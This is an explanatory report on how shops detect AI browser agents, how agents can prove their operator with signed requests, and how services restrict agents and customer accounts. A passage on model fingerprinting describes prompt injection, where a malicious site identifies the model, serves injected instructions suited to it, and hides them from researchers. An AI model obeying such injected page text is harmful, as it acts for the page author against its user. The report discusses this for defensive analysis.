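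The human samples are also too small to show that the error rate is low. Wang and colleagues tested their best classifier on a fifth of their data, including about 110 human visits, and it made no mistakes. But a detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of people would still have a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 110 visits. At a 2.7% error rate, the shop would wrongly flag more than 26,000 people a month, more than the number of agents it caught. The uncertainty is larger still, because each student contributed several visits.

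If the shop wanted only one flagged session in a hundred to be human, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 5,100. Confirming that with reasonable confidence would take a test on roughly 15,000 visits by different people with no false flags. None of the studies tested nearly that many. A large platform could run such a test on its own traffic, but it would first need to know which visits were human.

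The mistakes would also be uneven, because the same people would probably be flagged again and again. If errors were random, a customer who visits 50 times a year would have a 22% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 0.5% rate. But password managers fill in fields without a key press, and people who navigate by keyboard or dictate their text also leave few of the traces that marked the students as human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow group, and the volunteers in the study by Kang and colleagues all used one of the researchers' laptops. Disabled customers who rely on such tools could receive many of the wrong flags, even from a detector that performs well on average.

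How much these errors matter depends on what the shop does with a flag. It can correct for a known error rate if it only wants to estimate how many of its visitors are agents, but if it acts against individual accounts, each error affects a customer.

### When person and agent share a session

In all of these experiments, each visit was made entirely by a person or entirely by an agent. A local browser agent, however, shares its user's session. Customer 70418 might log in on Monday, browse for ten minutes on Wednesday, ask her agent to cancel the lamp order and then carry on shopping. A detector that gives the whole session one label will be wrong about part of it. If it averages over the session, ten minutes of human scrolling could hide ten seconds of automated clicking.

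The shop could instead judge each action, or a short series of actions. That would suit the problem better but leave very little evidence for each decision, since a cancellation may take three clicks and no typing. A pointer that appears on the button without crossing the page is suspicious, but every tap on a touchscreen looks like that.

Users and agents can also divide a single task. The agent might fill in a return form, which the customer then reads and submits herself, or she might type the reason for the return and leave the agent to send it. Even with perfect detection, the shop would know only who operated the page at each moment, not whether the customer had asked for the cancellation, which is what the two sides would argue about in a dispute.

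A shop could still use a per-action detector to ask for confirmation when an important action looks automated. A wrongly flagged customer would need one extra click. None of the studies tested this, and a test would need people who switch between using a site themselves and letting an agent use it.

### New agents and new versions

Each of the three classifiers also had a fixed list of possible answers. A classifier trained on seven agents and "human" has to put an eighth agent into one of those eight classes, and it may label the agent "human". Wang and colleagues say theirs isn't designed to identify unseen agents, though they think the differences between agents and people might also hold for those agents.

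Known agents change too. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint vary during their tests, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month study. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the same agents and expect that its performance may decline. A classifier's score from one month is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect agents the next year.

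In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of 14 language models was driving a browser agent. They left out one model at a time and checked whether the classifier could mark its visits as unfamiliar. The score was the probability that an unfamiliar visit gets a higher "unfamiliar" rating than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60 and the best reached 0.84. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of four sets of tasks, although it was among the easiest models to recognise once the classifier had been trained on it. A shop using such a detector would notice some new models and mistake others for familiar ones.

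When Lugoloobi and colleagues slowed their agents down by random amounts, their classifier's accuracy fell sharply, but retraining it on the slower agents took seconds and recovered most of the loss. Collecting all their recordings took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. A bot-detection company could easily afford to repeat that every month, while a single shop would probably have to buy detection as a service.

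### Identifying the model, and who benefits

The shop's log entries never included a browser agent's model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model from clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing alone. They assumed that the website already knew the visitor was an agent. Each model did up to 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its choices.

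The abstract reports an F1 score of up to 96%, which is the result for the most recognisable model. The average over all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The lowest score was 45%. Timing was the strongest clue, since models differ in how long they pause before acting and how much that pause varies. The average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events and took about 100 events to reach 72%, far more events than cancelling an order would produce.

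Accuracy also depended on the harness, falling almost to chance when the researchers trained a classifier on agents in one harness and tested it on the same models in another. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise combinations of model and harness, so a shop would need recordings of every combination its customers use.

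That is too unreliable to hold anyone to account. If the shop complained to an operator that a certain model had misread its cancellation page, it might well be naming the wrong model. A malicious website can tolerate far more errors, because it loses little by guessing wrong and each correct guess lets it choose which attack to use.

Lugoloobi and colleagues are most concerned about prompt injection, in which a page contains text meant to make an agent follow the page author's instructions instead of the user's. Different injections work on different models, so a site that knows the model can choose one likely to work. It can also show that text only to the targeted model, so a security researcher who checks the page with a different model would see nothing wrong. A site could use the same knowledge to serve pages that make an expensive model do needless work at the user's cost, or to turn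 away a competitor's model. The agent has no direct way to tell that a page is identifying it.

The user also has a privacy interest, because the scripts that look for agents record people too. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 150,000 people over two years, in which users' behaviour alone was enough to remove 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. In the example above, the shop would have to record 980,000 human sessions a month to find 19,000 agents.

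## How can a browser agent prove who runs it?

An operator can sign its agent's web requests using Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, and a service can check each signature against a key on the operator's website. A signature is much better evidence of who runs the agent than older methods provide, but it doesn't show what the customer asked the agent to do. If agents identified themselves reliably, shops would have less need to record how their customers type and scroll, though some engineers worry that wide use of the standard would make the web less open.

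### Why names and addresses are weak proof

Any script can put ChatGPT's name in its user-agent string, and an honest agent may have a reason to leave its own name out. For example, an agent built on Chromium may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth.

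An IP address is harder to fake because the site sends its replies there. But many operators rent servers from cloud companies, so the addresses an operator publishes also fall within a range the cloud company publishes as its own, and little ties them to the operator. An operator could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

A site can also look up the domain name for an address, a check known as reverse DNS. Willison looked up the address of a visitor to his site that claimed to be the crawler of Yandex, a Russian search engine, and got a name ending in spider.yandex.com. But whoever controls an address can give it any name, so a careful site then looks up the name to see whether it leads back to the same address. According to minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which develops internet standards, Mark Nottingham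 of Cloudflare objected in a July 2025 discussion that address checks depend on operators publishing their addresses and that reverse DNS causes operational problems.

An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site, as with an API key. That works for a few partners, but an operator whose agent may visit any site can't arrange a secret with all of them.

### Signing one cancellation

In Web Bot Auth, the operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2023) defined a general way to sign web requests, and the IETF has since published it as a standard. Web Bot Auth adds rules for automated clients.

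Suppose CloudHelper, the made-up operator from the earlier log entry, wants to sign the request that cancels order 55102. It first creates a key pair and publishes the public key on its website in a file called a key directory. The file has a standard address, ending in `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so services can find it.

For each request, CloudHelper's browser then writes out the parts it will sign, together with some details about the signature.

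*Illustrative entry: the text CloudHelper signs, simplified*

```
site      shop.example
method    POST
path      /account/orders/55102/cancel
sender    https://cloudhelper.example
created   14:02:11
expires   14:03:11
keyid     ending 8w0U
tag       web-bot-auth
```

The browser signs this text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. `Signature-Agent` gives CloudHelper's web address, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and the details, and `Signature` holds the signature.

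When the request arrives, the shop takes the address from `Signature-Agent`, downloads the directory over an encrypted connection and picks out the key that matches `keyid`. It rebuilds the text from the request and checks the signature. If someone has changed the path from order 55102 to order 55103, the check fails. The shop also refuses the request if the time in `expires` has passed. It can keep a copy of the directory instead of downloading it for every request.

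The `keyid` is a hash of the public key, which the shop can compute itself, so it needn't trust the label in the directory. The `tag` lets the shop ignore signatures made for another purpose.

The shop must store each key together with the address it came from. If it saves keys under their `keyid` alone, an attacker can publish a key on his own site and, once the shop has saved it, use it to sign a request that names cloudhelper.example as the sender. The shop finds the saved key by its `keyid`, confirms that the signature is valid and attributes the request to CloudHelper. CloudHelper couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the shop never looked at its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require services to look up the address and the key as a pair.

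### What the ChatGPT signature contained

The headers that Willison captured from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025 follow this pattern. They give times as seconds since the start of 1970.

| Field | Captured value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | https://chatgpt.com | Where to find the public key |
| Signed parts | Site, method, path, `Signature-Agent` | What nobody can change without breaking the signature |
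| `created` | 1754340838 | 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| `expires` | 1754344438 | 21:53:58 UTC, 3,600 seconds later |
| `keyid` | Starts with otMqcjr1 | Which of OpenAI's keys to use |
| `nonce` | A long random string | Different for each signature |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
| `alg` | ed25519 | The signing method |

Willison called this a "rock-solid way" to identify ChatGPT's agent. The signature shows that ChatGPT created it, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT sent the request carrying it. Willison's hosting company logged the request about two seconds after ChatGPT created the signature, which stayed valid for almost an hour after that. In that time, anyone with a copy could have replayed it by sending it to the same page again, and the request would have passed as another valid visit from ChatGPT. Encryption hides the signature from outsiders on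 the network, but the site, the company that filters its traffic and anyone who can read their logs can see it.

How much someone can do with a copied signature depends on which parts of the request it covers. The draft lets an operator sign only the site name and the `Signature-Agent` header.

| Part of the request | Smallest permitted signature | ChatGPT's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Covered | Covered |
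| Method (reading a page or submitting a form) | Not covered | Covered |
| Path | Not covered | Covered |
| Search terms after the path | Not covered | Not covered |
| Form contents | Not covered | None sent |
| Login cookie | Not covered | Not covered |

If CloudHelper used the smallest signature, a thief could copy it from a visit to the shop's home page and attach it to a cancellation. He would also need the customer's cookie, because the signature wouldn't log him in. With both, he could make it look as though CloudHelper had cancelled the order. A signature like ChatGPT's would work only on the page it was made for. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is long for one that works on every page of a site.

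A nonce, a value the sender uses only once, can stop replays within the signature's lifetime. The service records each nonce it receives and refuses any request that repeats one. A thief can't replace the nonce with a new one, because the signature covers it.

This works only if the service remembers each nonce until the signature expires. The number of nonces it stores is the rate of signed requests multiplied by how long each signature lasts. A service that gets 100 signed requests a second would store 360,000 nonces if signatures last an hour, or 6,000 if they last a minute. If it has several servers, they must all check the same list, or a thief could send a copied request to a different server. Meunier and Major don't require a nonce and let each service decide whether to enforce one.

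### Who checks the signatures

SeatGeek's *Chasing Signatures* describes how the ticket seller built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures. SeatGeek first wanted Fastly, the network that carries its traffic, to do the checking, but Fastly's standard tools didn't support the signing method, so its engineers added the check to SeatGeek's own gateway. They had to fix several small errors in how they rebuilt the signed text, such as including the search terms in the path, because even one misplaced quotation mark makes a valid signature fail.

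The check added 600 to 900 microseconds to each ChatGPT request, about 3% of the gateway's average delay. It runs only on requests that carry the signature headers, so ordinary customers don't wait longer. The timestamps, which SeatGeek says protect it from replays, stop only copied requests that arrive after the hour is up.

SeatGeek's example also shows the risk of keeping an old copy of a key. It pairs a request that ChatGPT signed on 11 August 2025 with a copy of OpenAI's public key marked as expiring on 8 August. OpenAI had presumably extended the expiry date in its directory. A site that used only the old copy would have had to either refuse a genuine request or ignore the expiry date.

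Services that keep copies of an operator's key directory also respond more slowly to a stolen key. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for services to download the new version. If a service refreshes its copy once a day, it could accept forged requests for up to a day after the operator removes the key.

Most sites would probably leave all this to a network provider. OpenAI says Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel check its cloud browser's signatures automatically. Site owners who use the first three set a rule to allow the traffic, while Vercel's customers don't need to change anything. OpenAI also asks sites that use HUMAN to let the cloud browser through at login and checkout, where a mistake could harm a customer most.

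### What a valid signature leaves unproven

A valid signature proves that someone with a key listed at a particular web address signed certain parts of a request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't prove who operates the agent, that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. Web addresses usually lead back to an owner, so a shop can reasonably treat a signature from chatgpt.com as OpenAI's. It can learn much less from the signature of a domain registered yesterday.

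The signature doesn't identify the user either. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the end user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual because sites could use the key to track that person.

A signature also doesn't show the agent's task. An operator could add a header stating the agent's purpose and sign that too, but the shop would have to trust the operator's claim. The charter rules out defining a common vocabulary for agents' purposes, so each operator would have to use its own terms.

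The signature also can't show the shop whether the action was permitted. If a prompt injection makes CloudHelper's agent cancel the lamp order, the signature is as valid as if the customer had requested the cancellation. SeatGeek kept its firewall rules, rate limits and checks for unusual traffic because a compromised agent can send harmful requests with valid signatures. Some payment protocols build on the same signing method and add details about a purchase.

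When one company's agent works in another company's browser, both can sign the same request. If the browser's signature covers the agent's, the service has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. But that doesn't prove the agent's operator authorised the browser to act for it.

Signatures are therefore more useful for letting agents in than for keeping them out. An operator that wants access has a reason to keep the same domain and build a good record, but a blocked operator can register a new domain or stop signing. Meunier and Major also warn that a service can't conclude anything from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

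*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card on which an operator states its identity, its agent's purpose, the rate of requests to expect and its keys. The shop could then compare the agent's behaviour with the card. If CloudHelper's card listed a few requests a minute and its agent sent hundreds, the shop could complain to CloudHelper that the agent had exceeded its published rate.

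### Where the standard stands

OpenAI was signing requests before the IETF had a working group on the subject. The IETF approved the group on 23 October 2025 and planned to have the technical specification ready by the end of April 2026 for the steering group that approves standards. But when the group met in November 2025, several engineers questioned whether it had defined the problem, and the chairs put off the detailed proposals. The IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides say that the group had no clear view of its scope.

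The draft by Meunier and Major became a working-group document on 1 September 2026 and had not yet gone to the steering group. It will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless they update it, and its details may still change. For example, it now requires a labelled form of the `Signature-Agent` header, while OpenAI's help page still describes the plain web address that Willison saw. Services may accept the older form but don't have to.

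### Browser agents on the user's own machine

OpenAI documents signing for its cloud browser, but its instructions to site owners don't cover the ChatGPT extension that works in a user's own Chrome. Signing is voluntary, and it is harder for agents that run on the user's computer, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini in Chrome.

The difficulty is where to keep the private key. Suppose CloudHelper also offers a browser extension. If every copy contains the same key, any user can extract it and sign a script's requests as CloudHelper. If each installation has its own key, its `keyid` would be the same on every site, so sites could use it to track the customer. CloudHelper could instead keep the key on its servers and have the extension ask for a signature before each request. The extension would then have to tell CloudHelper which page it was about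 to open, though the company already receives much of what is on the page if the model runs on its servers.

The last arrangement seems the most practical, and it would help when a person and an agent share a session. If the extension signed only the requests the agent caused, the shop could tell which actions in the customer's session were the agent's without tracking her mouse movements. But the customer controls her own computer, so a missing signature wouldn't prove that she had clicked the button herself.

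### Gatekeepers and well-resourced bots

Critics in the working group fear that signing would favour large companies. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor argued that if sites and unwanted bots keep trying to outwit each other anyway, the main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Nottingham, who had originally argued for the work, acknowledged that bots' reputations would build up over time and could concentrate the market. Alissa Cooper wanted the group to focus on well-intentioned independent operators with little money, since commercial ones would manage.

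Meunier replied that the aim was to give bots fair access to the internet. The design partly supports his claim. An operator needs a domain and a key to start signing, but doesn't need any site's permission, and any site can check the signature itself. The charter also commits the group to avoiding architectural bottlenecks.

The open design addresses the worry about who can sign, but a valid signature isn't enough to get an agent admitted to a site. Someone still has to decide which operators to admit, and for most sites that decision will start from a network provider's list. OpenAI can tell site owners which entry to look for at each provider. A new operator could sign its requests just as well and not appear on any of those lists. SeatGeek avoided depending on a provider's check, but it has engineers who could build its own, and a small shop usually doesn't.

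Another objection is that sites could block bots because they are useful to the public. Gillmor gave the example of a bot for Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop could refuse it or show it different prices. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) also mentions bots that look for discrimination on housing and job sites and bots that track law enforcement activity on government sites.

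Identifying the agent also reveals something about its user. Because customer 70418 is logged in, the shop learns from every signed request that she uses CloudHelper. It could refuse her that tool, offer her its own or add the fact to her profile. Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity and suggest a different protocol for agents that are meant to stay anonymous. An operator can use one key for all its customers, so the signature alone doesn't distinguish them. This protects people who browse without logging in, but the shop can still identify customer 70418 by her account.

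### An anonymous alternative

Rescorla and Barnes propose that bots prove they meet a standard without revealing their identity. CloudHelper would first register with an organisation they call an anchor. The anchor might charge a fee or check that CloudHelper is a real company, and would then issue an endorsement.

On its first visit to the shop, CloudHelper would prove that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the shop would not see the endorsement itself. The shop, or a company working for it, would then issue a credential that allows a set number of requests.

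To stop CloudHelper from collecting a second credential, the proof also contains a code tied to the endorsement, the shop's domain and the current time window. If CloudHelper applies again in the same window, the code is the same and the shop can refuse. Another shop would get a different code, so the two shops couldn't track CloudHelper by comparing records.

The shop could therefore limit each bot's traffic without knowing who runs it. But it couldn't allow or block a particular bot by name, or audit what that bot had done. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses in exchange for anonymity. Their scheme also doesn't hide IP addresses or fingerprints, and they warn that it hasn't yet had much security analysis. The IETF working group's July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes to each of the two proposals (IETF, 2026).

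The choice depends partly on what harm a site wants to prevent. At the November meeting, Rescorla argued that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic and not help them discriminate between bots. That approach suits bots that read public pages, since a price checker that stays within a limit does a shop little technical harm. But a single request to cancel something in a customer's account can do damage, and the shop would want to know which operator to contact. Signing seems the better fit for such requests, even though the shop then learns which tool the customer chose.

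### WebMCP

A page can also offer an agent a more direct way to act through WebMCP, which engineers at Google and Microsoft developed in a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web standards body. Google released an early version for developers to try in Chrome in 2026. Community-group drafts are proposals, not finished standards.

With WebMCP, the shop's page could describe a tool named "cancel order" that takes an order number. A browser agent that supports WebMCP could call that tool instead of looking for the right button. The tool runs in the open page and uses the customer's existing login, so the agent still has no credential of its own.

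A site can also add labels to an ordinary web form so that the browser offers it to agents as a tool. When an agent submits the form this way, the browser can set a flag called `agentInvoked` on the submission, which a script on the page can read. The shop's script could pass the flag to its server, which would then record in the log entry for the cancellation that an agent was involved.

The flag is weaker evidence than a signature because it doesn't identify the operator, and a customer who controls her browser could change it. An agent that clicks through the page in the usual way wouldn't set it. But the flag requires nothing of an honest customer, and the shop could use it to decide when to ask for a confirming click.

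## What do websites do to agents they recognise, and what happens to the user's account?

A shop that thinks an agent is at work can let it through or take a mild step, such as asking for a confirming click. It can also give the agent a test, slow it down, keep it off certain pages, block it or act against the customer's account. How much this affects the customer depends mostly on whether the agent has an identity separate from hers.

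### From letting an agent in to closing an account

Suppose the shop receives a signed request from CloudHelper's cloud browser. If the shop allows it, the agent gets the same page as anyone else. If the shop challenges it, the agent has to pass a test before the page loads. The shop can also slow the agent down with a rate limit, let it read product descriptions but keep it out of the checkout, or block it entirely. In every case, customer 70418 can still shop in her own browser, because the rule applies only to requests with CloudHelper's signature.

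If the agent works inside the customer's browser, the same measures affect her too. When a challenge appears and she solves it, the agent can continue with the pass she got. Precursor, a script described in Cloudflare's *Changelog*, limits this by monitoring behaviour throughout the session and checking the pass again when the behaviour changes. A site can require the check only on sensitive pages, such as the checkout. But if the agent's clicking makes the pass lapse, the customer presumably has to get a new one.

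Acting against the account is the harshest response because the penalty applies on all the customer's devices. It is also the easiest to carry out, because a shop only has to know that an agent used the account at some point, not which clicks were the agent's.

### Cloudflare's controls

Many sites handle AI agents through Cloudflare, which sorts AI traffic into three kinds: Search, Training and Agent. Agent covers automated visits made in real time for a person, including those by browser agents and by simpler bots that fetch a page for a chatbot. With Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, site owners can block each kind everywhere, block it on pages with ads, or allow it.

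Under defaults that Cloudflare set for 15 September 2026, new sites block Agent traffic on pages with ads. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare also planned to move existing free customers to these defaults if they hadn't changed their settings. The Decoder (2026) explains that the block is based on the idea that a page with ads is meant for human visitors. It covers verified agents as well as unverified ones that Cloudflare can classify, so an agent can't avoid it by proving its identity.

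A site owner who blocks agents in general can still make exceptions for the best-known "personal agents" (Cloudflare's term for agents that act on someone's behalf). OpenAI, for example, tells owners who want to admit ChatGPT's cloud browser to find "dots, OpenAI" in Cloudflare's list and set it to "Allow". A small operator that isn't on the list would have to persuade owners to write a rule for it by hand.

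According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026), a bot must identify itself honestly to count as verified. It can do this with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses or reverse DNS. It must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate and not be caught evading a site's preferences. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the company used to put agents that act for end users and sign their requests in a separate class, but since 1 July 2026 it has treated them as verified bots with the label "Intermediary".

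The label warns site owners about what Cloudflare calls "transitive trust". The shop may trust CloudHelper, but one of CloudHelper's users could be testing stolen cards. If the shop blocks CloudHelper, it stops that user along with every honest one. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user so that a site can block only the person responsible. That would make blocks fairer, but sites would also learn more about people who use agents.

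Another Cloudflare product, Account Abuse Protection, shows which recognised AI assistant logged in or signed up, and for which account. The shop can then restrict that account without blocking the assistant for everyone else. But it covers only logins and sign-ups, so it wouldn't show who cancelled the lamp order. It also wouldn't show an agent working in a session the customer opened on Monday, because that agent doesn't log in. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise look like ordinary traffic.

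### One hundred page loads an hour

To rate-limit its web pages, the shop has to count requests by session, account or IP address, and an agent may share any of these with its user.

Suppose a shop allows each account 100 page loads per clock hour. At 14:00, a customer asks the agent in her browser to compare lamps, and by 14:10 it has opened 95 pages. She then opens five pages herself, ending with the delivery page, and the shop refuses to load the payment page. She can't pay until 15:00.

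The table shows how many page loads she would have left at 14:10 if the shop counted in other ways.

| Limit counted by | Agent in her own browser | Cloud browser agent | Who else shares the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 5 | 100 | Nobody |
| Account | 5 | 5 | Anyone else using the account |
| IP address | 5 | 100 | Her household, or other CloudHelper users at the same address |

Counting by session seems best for a customer with a cloud agent, but it is easy to get around because logging in again starts a new session with another 100 pages. Counting by IP address can restrict other customers. If CloudHelper sends several customers' agents from one address, they share one limit, so the next customer's agent has only five pages left.

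The shop could raise the limit to 195, so that the customer would still have 100 pages after the agent's 95, but a program copying the catalogue would also get 195. A token bucket would be gentler on the customer. If the account starts with 100 tokens, uses one per page and gains one every 36 seconds, it has gained 16 by 14:10. After the agent's 95 pages, she can then open 21 pages straight away and another every 36 seconds. But the shop would have to accept almost 200 page loads in the first hour.

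The shop could also count the agent's pages separately within the customer's session, but it would have to decide whether the agent or the customer loaded each page, and it would sometimes be wrong. If the agent had its own token, the shop could give it a separate limit of 100 requests and leave the customer's 100 unchanged.

### What Amazon, eBay and Google forbid

Technical limits expire within an hour, but a customer who breaches a service's terms can lose her account. Amazon, eBay and Google have rules on agents, though Google's apply to a subscription to AI models rather than a shop.

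| | Amazon | eBay | Google Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Software that acts for someone, even partly on its own | Automated tools, including "buy-for-me agents" | Other companies' tools used with an Antigravity login |
| What it requires | The agent must identify itself and stop if Amazon asks | eBay's express permission | A separate API key |
| Penalty | Refused service, cancelled orders or a closed account | A limited, suspended or closed account | A suspended or closed account |

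Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) permits agents if every request has "Agent/" and the agent's name in the user-agent string. Agents must also answer truthfully if asked whether they are computers, and they may not imitate the speed of human typing or complete a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from computers). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the identification rule still in force in September 2026. Amazon has announced similar requirements for software that sellers use.

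An agent that sends Chrome's ordinary user-agent string breaks Amazon's rule with every request. The rule applies to anyone who uses or allows an agent, so it covers customers as well as operators, though few customers would know what their agent puts in that string. Customers also accept responsibility for everything done under their accounts. The penalties in the table come from a general clause that lets Amazon act "in its sole discretion", and the agent rules don't set out graduated penalties, such as a warning before an account is closed.

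eBay's rule is stricter. It already banned robots and other automated tools without permission, and in a version effective from 20 February 2026 it added examples. As Morton (2026) shows in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, these include "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". A customer might conclude that she may use an agent if she approves each order herself. But the ban still covers any "automated means", so approving the order may not be enough. The penalty is less certain than the ban, since it comes from an older copy of the agreement on eBay's Canadian site and from ConductAtlas's summary of a later revision.

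Antigravity, Google's coding tool, gives subscribers access to Gemini models. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, Google's FAQ forbids using Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode with an Antigravity login and suggests an API key instead. DeepakNess (2026), a developer's blog, quotes Google's warning that breaking the rule is grounds for suspension or termination.

### Google's restrictions in February 2026

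Google enforced that rule over a weekend, and by 23 February 2026 it had restricted Antigravity users who had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to their subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, Google DeepMind engineer Varun Mohan wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had made the service worse for everyone else. He also acknowledged that some of the restricted users hadn't known about the rule.

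OpenClaw was using a login token issued for Antigravity, much as a browser agent uses a customer's session. Google could evidently identify the accounts involved, but it cut off the subscriber's own access to Antigravity as well as OpenClaw's. In a forum post titled *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one customer complained of an "instant lockout" with no email or grace period. Another, in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, said he had corrected the offending setting the evening before he lost access, which halted his work for a conservation charity.

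Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, including one who, according to DeepakNess, had connected OpenClaw only to Gmail. The OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) repeats the claim about whole accounts, but it is an AI-generated incident summary and adds little independent evidence. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut access only to Antigravity. At least one restricted user reported that the Gemini web app still worked, so Google's statement seems right for some users, but the reports of wider bans remain unconfirmed.

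On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted over third-party tools. It kept its ban on those tools and promised clear steps for recovering accounts in future. Users had mixed experiences with appeals. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user said that he had deleted the forbidden tools and submitted Google's appeal form several times but received no reply. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, reported automated rejections.

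The problem continued after the reinstatement. In *Request for Account Review*, a user said he lost access in mid-April after trying OpenCode with his Gemini login, and that he received no email or reinstatement form. Nobody has checked these users' reports, but Google's announcements confirm the restrictions and the reversal.

Anthropic has a similar rule. Engineer's Codex reports that logins from Claude subscriptions may be used only in Claude Code and Claude.ai, and that Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2024 but did not enforce it for a long time. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic recognised other companies' tools by their fingerprints and blocked them. Subscribers blocked this way lose the tool but keep the service, though DeepakNess says that Anthropic also banned some users before backing down.

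A shopper who loses an account has a slower, more formal route to dispute the closure. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, explains that under Amazon's terms of 14 August 2026, she must contact customer service, file a notice of dispute and negotiate for 60 days. She can then go to individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, or to a small claims court if the dispute qualifies. An arbitrator's decision for one customer isn't binding in another's case, so each customer whose account Amazon closes over an agent would have to argue the point again. eBay also sends disputes to individual arbitration, and Morton notes that only new users can still opt out.

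### Why services restrict agents, and why people want them

Google's main reason was load. A subscription has a fixed price, so a customer whose agent runs day and night costs far more to serve than one who types a few questions. With an API key, Google can charge for what the agent uses. The argument is weaker for a shop whose customer wants an agent to cancel one order, but an agent that opens 95 pages to compare lamps adds traffic, especially if thousands of customers use one.

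eBay worries about fairness between buyers as well as its own revenue. A fast agent can beat people to scarce goods, and MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* mentions scalping, buying such goods to resell at a higher price. Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, describes the aim as protecting the experience of human shoppers. An agent can also order the wrong thing, and the shop then has to deal with the return and perhaps a dispute over who should pay.

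Advertising gives shops a reason to refuse even a well-behaved agent. PPC Land reports that Amazon's advertising revenue reached $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 26% in a year. That income depends on people looking at sponsored products. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest item skips them, and one that loads the full page may register an ad view even though no person saw the ad.

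Customers want agents partly to save time, but some have a greater need for them. A person who can't use a mouse, or who finds long forms hard to follow, might rely on an agent to shop without another person's help. A store that bans agents could shut that person out without meaning to.

Operators suspect that services also want to hold back competitors. Google's restrictions came about a week after OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI, and VentureBeat points out that the ban kept a tool linked to a rival away from Google's models. Amazon sets conditions for agents on its own site, but it has tested an agent, Buy For Me, that offers goods from other shops' sites inside Amazon's app. Morton reports complaints from small businesses that the agent used their product data without consent.

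Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* acknowledges that Cloudflare's verified programme is useful to Cloudflare's customers, but calls it "centralized and curated" because operators must apply and generate enough traffic.

Server load and fraud are good reasons to limit how fast an agent works or to check before it spends money, but they don't justify refusing an agent that is cancelling one order for its user. Advertising and competition give a service reasons to refuse that agent, but those reasons protect the service's income more than its customers.

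### Why an operator might stay undeclared

If a shop blocks agents that identify themselves but misses most of the others, an operator does better by hiding its agent. Suppose an operator called CloudHelper gains 10 points from a finished task and nothing if its agent identifies itself and is blocked. An undeclared agent gets through 90% of the time, and when the shop catches it, CloudHelper loses 5 points in refunds and complaints. Staying undeclared is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points on average.

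*Illustrative payoffs to CloudHelper for each task*

| | Shop blocks declared agents | Shop admits declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| CloudHelper declares its agent | 0 | 10 |
| CloudHelper leaves it undeclared | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If CloudHelper has to choose one policy for all the sites it visits, declaring itself is better than hiding only if more than 85% of them admit declared agents. If half of them do, the penalty for getting caught would have to rise from 5 points to more than 40 before declaring became the better policy. Better detection would encourage declaring more than a larger penalty would. If sites caught half of all undeclared agents, hiding would be worth only 2.5 points, and declaring would be better once more than a quarter of sites admitted declared agents. But a stricter detector would also flag more human customers by mistake.

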